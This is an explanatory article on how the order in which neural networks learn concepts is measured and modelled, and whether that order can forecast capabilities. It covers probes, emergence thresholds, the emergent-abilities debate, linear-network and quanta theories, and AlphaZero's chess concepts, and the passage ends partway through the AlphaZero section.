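# The order in which neural networks learn concepts, and whether it can forecast capabilities

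## What it means for a concept to emerge, and how an order is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in small steps to bring the network's output closer to a target. The loss measures how far the output is from the target. For a language model, the target is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, averaged over many tokens. During training, developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A training run's seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and often the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed end up with different weights.

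Loss usually falls smoothly during training, and the curve shows little about what a network has learned by any given step. Trott (2026), in *How a model got its weights*, notes that each point on the curve averages over many contexts, so it would look much the same whether a model learned parts of speech, grammatical constructions and word meanings together or at quite different stages. To find the order, researchers choose a set of concepts (properties of the input that people can name and label, such as "this verb is in the past tense") or capabilities (things the model can do, measured by its outputs on a task). They test for each one separately at every checkpoint and record when it first appears. The order is of interest partly because, if it is known, someone monitoring a training run might be able to predict a dangerous capability before it appears.

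### Stable, human-like, predictive

Three claims about such an order are easily confused, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the order is stable, meaning that different runs learn things in roughly the same sequence. The second is that it resembles the sequence in which people learn. The third is that it is predictive, meaning that someone who has seen the first part of a run can say what comes next.

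An order can be stable without depending on how children learn to talk. Trott describes work in which language models' predictions came to resemble simple word-frequency counts early in training, then counts of word pairs, then counts of longer and longer sequences. This pattern recurs across models of different sizes and training texts. A stable order also isn't enough to forecast capabilities. Even if A, B and C always arrive in that order, we can't infer from this where an unmeasured skill D belongs, or whether C will follow B after a thousand training steps or a hundred thousand.

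A network's learning order can also match the human order even if it isn't stable across runs. Three skills have six possible orders, so one run in six will match the children's order by chance. The average order over many runs may match it even when the individual runs differ from one another.

Finally, prediction doesn't require either of the other two. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the network design behind current language models) to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of the input bits. The networks learned the outputs in abrupt jumps, and the order differed between random seeds. This is perhaps unsurprising, since every output depended on the same number of inputs and none was obviously easier to learn. But a signal within a single run could still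 be used to predict that run's next jump, even if other runs learned the outputs in a different order.

### Probes and behavioural tests

There are two main ways to determine when a network learns a concept. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. If the probe can tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones using only those numbers, they contain information about tense. A behavioural test checks the network's output in a situation where the right answer requires the concept. A network may encode information without using it, so Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, ran both kinds of test on the same checkpoints of a network that plays the board game Hex.

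A high probe score is hard to interpret on its own, because the probe is itself trained and can memorise the answers if it has enough capacity and labelled examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed comparing the probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising which word gets which label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

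On the activations of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by a tenth of a point.

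Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a result. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes were more accurate on the first layer because it made individual words easier to identify. The same could happen between two checkpoints. A probe's score may rise because the concept has formed, or only because individual words have become easier to tell apart, so a study that dates concepts by probing needs a control at every checkpoint.

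Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that control tasks are too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solver only memorises. Belinkov adds in a review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Both objections concern how to build the baseline, and nobody in the dispute defends using raw accuracy without one.

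Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and filtered the training data so that every main verb was in the past tense, which made tense useless for the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal amount of unfiltered data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors. When similar networks started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance.

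Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects and found that what probes could read often differed from what the model used. They tested use with activation patching, which copies some activations from the model's run on one image into its run on another to see whether the answer changes. In the last layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that held objects, yet copying those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse on the same patches, but copying the activations changed the answer from one to two or from two to one. A probe can therefore date a concept too early, when the information is present but unused, or too late, when the network already relies on something the probe reads poorly. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality*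 (2026) reports that many of the features a probe relies on have little effect on the model's own output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions should then confirm.

Behavioural tests come closer to measuring whether a network uses a concept, but a network can pass one for the wrong reason. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the right answer without understanding the sentence's structure. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, separated such sentences from those in which the two nouns differ in number. On their hardest construction, the small language models they trained scored above chance overall but not on the sentences where the shortcut fails, so using the overall score to date the concept would have recorded when the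 models learned the shortcut.

### Emergence time and rank correlation

Each test gives a score at every checkpoint, so researchers need a rule for deciding at which checkpoint a concept has emerged. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the emergence time of a task as the first checkpoint at which the score passes a threshold, and considers two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is a fixed score, such as 80% accuracy, that is the same for every model. A relative threshold is a fixed percentage of the model's best score on that task, such as 90%.

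The choice of threshold can change the order completely. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two invented models on four tasks each at six checkpoints. The last two columns give the emergence time under an absolute threshold of 50% and under a relative threshold of 90% of the best score.

| Model and task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Above 50% | 90% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
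| A: copy a word | 55 | 70 | 80 | 92 | 96 | 100 | 1 | 4 |
| A: form a plural | 20 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 65 | 66 | 2 | 2 |
| A: name a capital city | 10 | 30 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| A: add two numbers | 0 | 5 | 20 | 52 | 75 | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| B: copy a word | 70 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| B: form a plural | 30 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 98 | 2 | 6 |
| B: name a capital city | 10 | 35 | 60 | 75 | 78 | 80 | 3 | 4 |
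| B: add two numbers | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 52 | 54 | 5 | 5 |

Under the absolute threshold, both models learn copying first, then plurals, capitals and addition. Under the relative threshold, model A's order is plurals, capitals, copying, addition, and model B's is copying, capitals, addition, plurals. Most of this disagreement comes from the plural task. Model A stalls at 66% on it and so reaches the relative threshold early, while model B keeps improving until the end of training.

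Spearman's rho puts a number on the agreement. Rank the tasks in each model, take the difference d between the two ranks of each task, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. With the absolute threshold every d is zero, so ρ = 1. With the relative threshold the ranks for copying, plurals, capitals and addition are 3, 1, 2, 4 in model A and 1, 4, 2, 3 in model B. The differences are 2, 3, 0 and 1 in size, their squares add up to 14, and ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The curves are the same in both calculations.

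The choice of threshold depends on its purpose. An absolute threshold shows when a model became good enough at something to matter, which is what a person worried about a hazardous capability wants to know. Its weakness is that a score of 50% is pure guessing on a two-way choice but may be impressive on an open question. A relative threshold shows when a model did most of its learning on a task, however well it ended up doing. It is less useful for forecasting because it is calculated from the model's best score, which isn't known until the run is over. In one study, Evanson and colleagues used a relative threshold of 90% of final accuracy to time the skills and an absolute threshold of 55% to compare models with children. Liu, Sun and colleagues found a consistent order across models only with absolute thresholds.

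Tasks that a model never learns also need a ranking convention. Liu, Sun and colleagues tie them all for last place, which is sensible but can raise the correlation considerably. If we add two tasks that neither model ever learns to the example and tie them for last place, ρ rises from −0.4 to 0.59 (with ties, ρ is the ordinary correlation between the averaged ranks). The two models still disagree just as much about the order of the learned tasks. The correlation rises only because both models fail to learn the same two tasks.

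When there are few tasks, two models can also learn them in the same order by chance. Four tasks have 24 possible orders, so two random orders match about 4% of the time. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, Evanson and colleagues shuffled the ranks of one model in each pair and recomputed the average correlation, repeating this a thousand times.

### Sequential and parallel learning

The order of emergence times also doesn't show whether a network learned skills sequentially or in parallel. In sequential learning, a skill starts to improve only after an easier one has been learned, while in parallel learning all skills start improving together but at different speeds.

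Suppose skill A climbs steadily from 0 to 100% over the first 1,000 steps. In the sequential case, skill B stays at zero until step 1,000, then climbs steadily to 100% by step 2,000. In the parallel case, B starts at once but climbs more slowly, and would take 3,000 steps to reach 100%. In both cases A crosses 50% at step 500 and B at step 1,500, but at step 1,000 B is at 33% in the parallel case and still at zero in the sequential one. B's own score could therefore give early warning in the parallel case, while a forecaster would have to rely on A in the sequential case. To tell the two cases apart, Evanson and colleagues checked whether each skill was already improving over the first three checkpoints, which were 100 steps apart. This test works only if the checkpoints are close together.

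The training method can determine which pattern appears. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task began to improve quickly only after the network had learned the common one, and it took about twice as long in all, not the ten times one might expect. They named this the Domino effect. They then used a simplified model of it to compare optimizers, the rules for adjusting the weights to reduce error. One optimizer uses only the sign of each component of the gradient (the direction in which the weights should move). With this rule, the common task determines nearly every sign until its error is gone, so the rarer task makes little progress before then. Under plain gradient descent, the two tasks don't interfere, and the rarer one improves slowly from the start. Adam,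 the optimizer they had used on the real network, fell in between.

A still simpler model of theirs shows why both patterns can produce the same order. Let uᵢ be the part of skill i that is still missing, from 1 down to 0, and pᵢ the skill's frequency. Then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀),

where η is a learning rate and N₀ stands for wasted effort. All skills share the same denominator, so it cancels when one compares any two of them, and the solution is uᵢ = C^pᵢ for a single quantity C that falls from 1 towards 0. The more frequent skill therefore passes any fixed level first, always. If N₀ is large, the denominator hardly changes and every skill improves from the beginning at its own rate. If N₀ is small, the frequent skills take up most of the learning until they are nearly complete. The picture goes from parallel to something close to sequential, and the order of the crossings stays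 the same.

### The dispute over abrupt emergence

The word "emergent" became popular in this field through a claim about model size rather than training time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend of the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (weights). LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

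Wei and colleagues acknowledged that a score requiring an exactly correct answer could hide gradual improvement, because it gives no credit for getting closer. On six tasks they checked, the loss on the correct answer was already improving while the usual scores were still near chance. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps in scores, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that could be partly right.

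A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains most apparent emergence. If a model gets each token right with probability p, the chance of a perfect L-token answer is about pᴸ. This assumes that the tokens are independent, which Schaeffer et al. admit is untrue. For a five-token answer, p = 0.5 gives 3%, p = 0.8 gives 33%, and p = 0.95 gives 77%. Steady improvement per token can therefore look sudden when only perfect answers count, even though the expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect, because the score on a question jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most likely.

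In support of this, they found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in an annotated list from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps in performance disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance.

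Later work has accepted this mechanism but disputed how much it explains. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) points out that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to grade arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested checkpoints of their own models on two multiple-choice exams, using continuous scores such as the probability of the correct option. Performance still turned upward once the training loss fell below a certain value. By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of several thousand public models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition across the whole population.

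Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest how to reconcile these findings. They trained small transformers on addition, using hundreds of seeds at each size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed, even when scored on a continuous measure. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size. Anyone who trains only one model per size, as is usual for expensive models, sees a jump when consecutive models fall in different clusters. The jump between two models can therefore be real even though the probability of success changes smoothly. This seems the best account available, though the evidence for larger language models comes from partly reset networks of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, because hundreds of full training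 runs would be too expensive.

The result of Baherwani and colleagues is more directly relevant to dating a capability within a run. They took public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small language models, and dated a capability by the first checkpoint at which the correct next token was the model's most likely one. The probability of that token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Because this probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced the jump. But the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, so a rise spread over 900 steps would look just as abrupt.

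Scoring can distort an order even when the jumps are genuine. By the formula above, accuracy passes 50% when p reaches 0.5 for a one-token answer, but only when p reaches about 0.87 for a five-token answer. Two skills whose per-token accuracy improves at the same rate will then appear to emerge one after the other. Because answer lengths are the same for every model, this order will repeat across models, and a rank correlation would include it as agreement about the order of learning. Liu, Sun and colleagues score all their tasks by exact match, so some of the agreement they find could be due to answer length. Measuring when each task emerges a second time, using the average probability per correct token, would show how much.

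## Small models in which the order of learning can be calculated

In a few simple networks, researchers can calculate the order of learning from the data before training begins. These calculations may help explain why training runs with different seeds learn things in a similar order. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) calculated the order for linear networks and found that they learn the strongest patterns in the data first. In other models, the order depends on how often a skill is useful and how complex it is.

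### Strong patterns come first

A two-layer linear network computes its output as ŷ = W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns, because the size of each layer's updates depends on the other layer's weights.

The theory starts from the input-output correlation matrix C, the sum of yxᵀ over all training examples, where y is the correct output for x. It records how strongly each output goes with each input. A standard tool of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits any such matrix into separate patterns, or modes:

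C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links one combination of inputs (v) to one combination of outputs (u), and its singular value s measures the strength of the link.

Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with one another, that the learning rate is small, and that the starting weights are small and arranged so that the modes don't interfere. Each mode then develops on its own. Let c₁ and c₂ be its strength in the first and second layers, and a = c₁c₂ its strength in the whole network. Gradient descent on the squared error gives

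τ dc₁/dt = c₂(s − a) and τ dc₂/dt = c₁(s − a),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If c₁ and c₂ start out equal they stay equal, and their product follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow at first because a is close to zero, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. Integrating from a starting value a₀ gives the time the mode takes to reach half its final strength:

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

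With a₀ = 0.01, a mode with s = 4 reaches half its final strength at 0.75τ, one with s = 2 at 1.32τ, and one with s = 1 at 2.30τ. The logarithm changes little with s, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

The formula also shows when different seeds should give the same order. A seed affects the timing through a₀, which appears only inside the logarithm. For the mode with s = 1 to be learned before the one with s = 2, it would have to start at about 0.066, nearly seven times the other's starting strength. If the singular values were 1 and 1.1, a start 39% stronger would be enough. The order should therefore vary between seeds mainly among patterns of similar strength.

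With only one layer of weights, by contrast, every mode that starts from zero reaches half its final strength at the same time, 0.69τ, so a relative threshold gives no order of learning. An absolute threshold of 0.5 still gives one, because stronger modes rise toward higher final values and pass 0.5 sooner. In the example above, the modes pass it at 0.13τ, 0.29τ and 0.69τ, from strongest to weakest.

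### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same three researchers, applies the theory to knowledge about living things. The network receives an item's name and has to produce its properties. The table below adds two properties, growing and having roots, to one of their examples.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
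|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each item has its own input unit and appears once, the correlation matrix is this table. The matrix has four modes, and the growth law shows when each is learned for a₀ = 0.01.

| What the mode captures | Singular value | Time to half strength |
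|---|---|---|
| What the four items have in common | 2.65 | 1.05τ |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 1.49τ |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 2.30τ |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 2.30τ |

The contrast between animals and plants is stronger because it involves all four items and six of the seven properties in the table, while the contrast between canary and salmon involves only two items and two properties. Saxe and colleagues showed that the pattern also holds in larger hierarchies. They generated data from a branching tree in which properties occasionally change along a branch, and calculated that broader distinctions have larger singular values.

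Knowledge of a single fact doesn't have to improve steadily, though. In this example, the network's score for "salmon flies" rises to about 0.3 at 1.8τ and then falls back to zero. Half the animals in the table fly, and by 1.8τ the network has learned most of what the animals have in common but has only begun to separate the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to those of children who believe that worms have bones. The errors also complicate testing, because the score for "canary flies" at 1.8τ is 0.57. A test with a pass mark of 0.5 would count that fact as learned, even though the salmon still gets more than half the canary's score.

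The broad-to-fine order resembles a long-standing account of how children's concepts develop. Rogers and McClelland had already simulated this order with nonlinear networks, which separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual species last. The evidence from children is mixed. People learn names fastest at an intermediate level, so they learn "bird" before both "animal" and "robin". Saxe and colleagues reply that naming tests involve older children, and that children may still learn broad distinctions first, before they can talk. But they acknowledge that people often learn intermediate categories first even in experiments with artificial categories, where the experimenter controls how often each one appears.

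The theory can also produce that result if the intermediate categories differ sharply enough, because they then have the largest singular values and the network learns them first. It predicts that a network learns strong patterns before weak ones, so the network learns broad patterns before fine ones only when the broad patterns are stronger in the data. Whether a network learns in the same order as a child then depends on whether its training data have the same structure as the child's experience.

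### Tests in small transformers

Two recent studies looked for the same order in transformers. Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, trained a one-layer transformer on 92 three-word sentences such as "robin can fly". The model first learned which endings usually follow "can" or "has", regardless of the item. It then separated plants from animals, birds from fish and trees from flowers, and later oak from pine. The stronger modes came first, as in the linear theory. One of these modes was a pattern of red and yellow colours that cut across the biological categories, and the model learned it before it separated oak from pine. For a time, the model also predicted that pines have leaves.

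This is a fairly weak test for large models. Each sentence contained only one item, so the model hardly had to learn which earlier words to attend to, even though doing so is central to how transformers work. The similarities it learned between the eight items did correlate at 0.73, on average, with those in ten pretrained language models. But that comparison used models that were already trained, so it doesn't show the order in which they learned these similarities.

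Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied a matrix that records which words ever follow which contexts. They showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a model learns each mode of this matrix at a time proportional to 1/s. Their two-layer transformer, trained on sentences about organisms, distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data and learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

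Their derivation uses squared error instead of the usual language-model loss, and it treats the model's representation of each context as freely adjustable, ignoring the architecture that has to compute it. They found that in samples of ordinary text, a single mode usually didn't match anything a person could name. Recognisable categories, such as past-tense verbs, appeared only when they combined five to seven modes. So even if someone calculated the modes of a large training corpus, the order of the modes would not directly give an order of concepts.

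Saxe and colleagues found that a small nonlinear network followed their curves closely on one hierarchical task, but they thought this would probably depend on the task. They expected the equations to describe nonlinear networks well only early in training, while the networks still behave almost linearly.

### Frequent skills come first

A language model may also learn one skill before another because it has more opportunities to practise the first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a model learns in units called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm, and that each is either learned completely or not at all. Some quanta help predict more tokens than others, and under this theory a well-trained model learns the most useful first.

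They further assume that usefulness follows a power law. The k-th most useful quantum helps on a fraction of tokens

pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1),

with α greater than zero. If every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps, then the loss still to be removed after n quanta is the sum of pₖ over all k greater than n, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. Many abrupt gains therefore add up to a smooth curve. To get a timetable, they suppose that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/pₖ. With α = 0.4, the tenth quantum takes 25 times as long as the first, and the hundredth about 630 times as long.

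Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. The tasks were equally hard, but their frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, the average loss fell smoothly, and the networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. In the experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, where frequency and difficulty were both equal, the order changed with the seed. Together, these results suggest that differences in frequency can set the order when difficulty is equal. But Michaud and colleagues used one seed for their experiments on data size, and when they varied network size, they saw signs that the starting weights affected which tasks a network learned.

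The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, so if quanta exist, most tokens depend on more than one of them. To find candidate quanta, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens whose gradients in the smallest Pythia model were similar. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory. But it measures how often a finished model uses its skills, and the researchers did not check whether the model had learned the larger groups first.

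Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. For forecasting, a more serious problem may be that their theory treats these discrete skills, or quanta, as independent, although some skills plainly require others. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. A model could then learn a rare skill that needs no others before a more frequent one whose components it has not yet learned.

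The predicted timing of learning is also less certain than the predicted order. Liu and colleagues compared the quanta model with their Domino model, in which a network learns a rare task only after a common one. They report that the quanta model predicts well how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The Domino model predicts the same exponent for both, which they consider closer to published results, though they don't claim that it fully describes scaling.

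### Simple functions come first

Complexity can produce an order even when frequency plays no part. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a simpler classifier could explain. Let F be the network's answers, L those of a linear classifier, and Y the true labels. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

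μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

where I(F;Y) is the information F gives about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is what F adds for someone who already knows L.

One of their tasks was to sort images of ten kinds of object into two groups of five kinds each. When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the information that the network's predictions gave about the labels. A random classifier of equal quality would have accounted for 31%. They then trained an 18-layer network and compared it with networks of two, four and six layers. The shallower networks accounted for its early progress, then one after another stopped accounting for further gains, though the stages were less distinct for four and six layers. The 18-layer network also kept what it had learned in the simple stages.

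Nakkiran and colleagues leave open how to measure complexity, and say that the right measure may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. But if the only way to tell that one skill is simpler than another is that networks learn it earlier, then the claim that networks learn simple functions first can't be used to forecast anything.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) avoids this problem by defining a function as simple if a network can express it with few hidden units. Depending on the architecture, the hidden units are neurons, image filters or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other tokens).

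Their explanation relies on saddle points, places where the error surface is flat but some direction still leads downhill. Suppose the linear network has fully learned the animal-plant mode and has none of the canary-salmon mode. Then s − a is zero for the first and a is zero for the second, so neither changes. In practice the second mode starts slightly above zero, so learning slows near this point and then speeds up as the mode grows. The network passes from one saddle to the next, adding a little complexity each time. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, point out that an animal's apparent switches between strategies could arise the same way, without the animal deliberately testing hypotheses.

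Complexity can also depend on whether a task has useful intermediate steps. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define a task's leap as, roughly, the largest number of new input variables a network must discover at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds a single new variable, while the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that with d inputs, learning time grows roughly as d raised to the power of the leap or of 2, whichever is larger. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 for the first function and a million for the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove a version of this for one class of functions and two-layer networks. Performance on easier tasks would give little warning that a network will learn a task with a large leap, since the task has no intermediate terms to learn first.

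These results are hard to extend to large transformers. The saddle account applies only when the starting weights are small. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyses the escape from the first saddle and only suggests that the network then passes through a sequence of others. A different theory covers infinitely wide networks. As *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) summarises it, the starting weights and architecture already fix these networks' preference for simple functions.

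The order of learning also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that a simplified version of the Muon optimizer removes the tendency to learn one mode, or one attention head, at a time. Muon rescales each update so that all its singular directions have about the same size. In the linear network, every mode therefore grows at the same speed until it reaches its final strength, s. Weak modes reach half their final strength before strong ones do, which reverses the order under ordinary gradient descent. Two models trained on the same data could therefore learn in different orders if they use different optimizers.

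### What changes with the data mixture

Developers mix web pages, books, code and other sources in different proportions, so an order found in one model is useful for another only if it survives a change of mixture. In the linear network the effect is easy to calculate when two subjects share no items or properties. If one subject makes up a fraction p of the examples, the growth law for its modes becomes

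τ da/dt = 2pa(s − a),

and every time in that subject is multiplied by 1/p.

Suppose subject A has a mode with s = 2 and subject B has one with s = 1. With equal shares of the training data, A's mode reaches half strength at 2.65τ and B's at 4.60τ. If A's share falls to 20%, the times become 6.62τ and 2.87τ. The order reverses when A's share drops below about 37%, but the order within each subject never changes. When subjects do have items or properties in common, as they do in most real text, a new mixture can also change the modes themselves, so the modes calculated for the old mixture may no longer apply.

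The quanta model similarly predicts that doubling the share of code in the training text doubles the frequency of skills useful only in code and halves the time needed to learn them, while skills equally useful everywhere are learned at the same time as before. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This is harder than counting how often a topic appears, because a skill such as arithmetic can help predict a receipt or a football table that never mentions arithmetic. In the Domino model, a rare skill that becomes somewhat more common is still learned after the most common ones, so it may be learned only slightly earlier.

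If complexity sets the order, changing the proportions should matter less, as long as the data still contain enough examples that require the complex skill. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), the data contained no such examples. A simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, and the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features made no difference. Training on a new mixture that includes cases where the simple feature fails could therefore produce a skill that never appeared under the old mixture, however long training lasted.

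The mixture can also change how hard a skill is to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work showing that networks can learn odd-or-even tasks that are otherwise very hard when the inputs are unevenly distributed. It also cites a study in which transformers failed to learn from specially constructed noisy datasets because they are strongly biased toward simple functions.

On all these accounts, different models are most likely to learn skills in the same order when the skills draw on the same kind of text, because changing the mix of training data speeds up or slows down their learning together. The order is least likely to carry over for skills that draw on different sources, such as writing code and recalling medical facts, because their relative frequency depends on what each developer chose to include.

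## Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers wrote the training data for the small models above and could trace the order of learning back to that data. Larger networks usually learn from data that people produced, such as labels for image classifiers and text for language models. If such a network learns concepts that people recognise, it may have learned them from that data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, is a cleaner test because it starts from random weights and the rules of the game, and learns only by playing against itself. If its concepts resemble those of chess players, the resemblance must come from the game or from the design of the program.

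*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looks for human chess concepts in the program throughout its training. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was on the team.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, its prediction of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and compute better move probabilities. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's probabilities and the game's actual result. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, each on 4,096 positions from recent games, and every 1,000 steps they updated the version that played those games. The data therefore changed as the network improved, which the linear theory does not account for. If a network often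 gives pieces away, for example, its training data will contain many of those mistakes.

### Building a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. Some concepts are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the side to move still has both bishops, and others are quantities, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that scores a position by adding up terms its programmers wrote by hand. The team wrote 116 more.

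They then took 100,000 human games from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and computed the concepts and the network's activations for each position that remained. For every concept, they trained a separate linear probe on each of the network's 20 blocks (groups of layers) at each checkpoint. With c for the concept and z for the activations, the probe for a quantity chooses weights w and a constant b that minimise

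average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|.

The second term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe reads the concept from relatively few activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used a logistic version of the probe. They trained each probe on at most 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 others. For quantities, the score is r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe explains. For yes-or-no concepts, it is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero.

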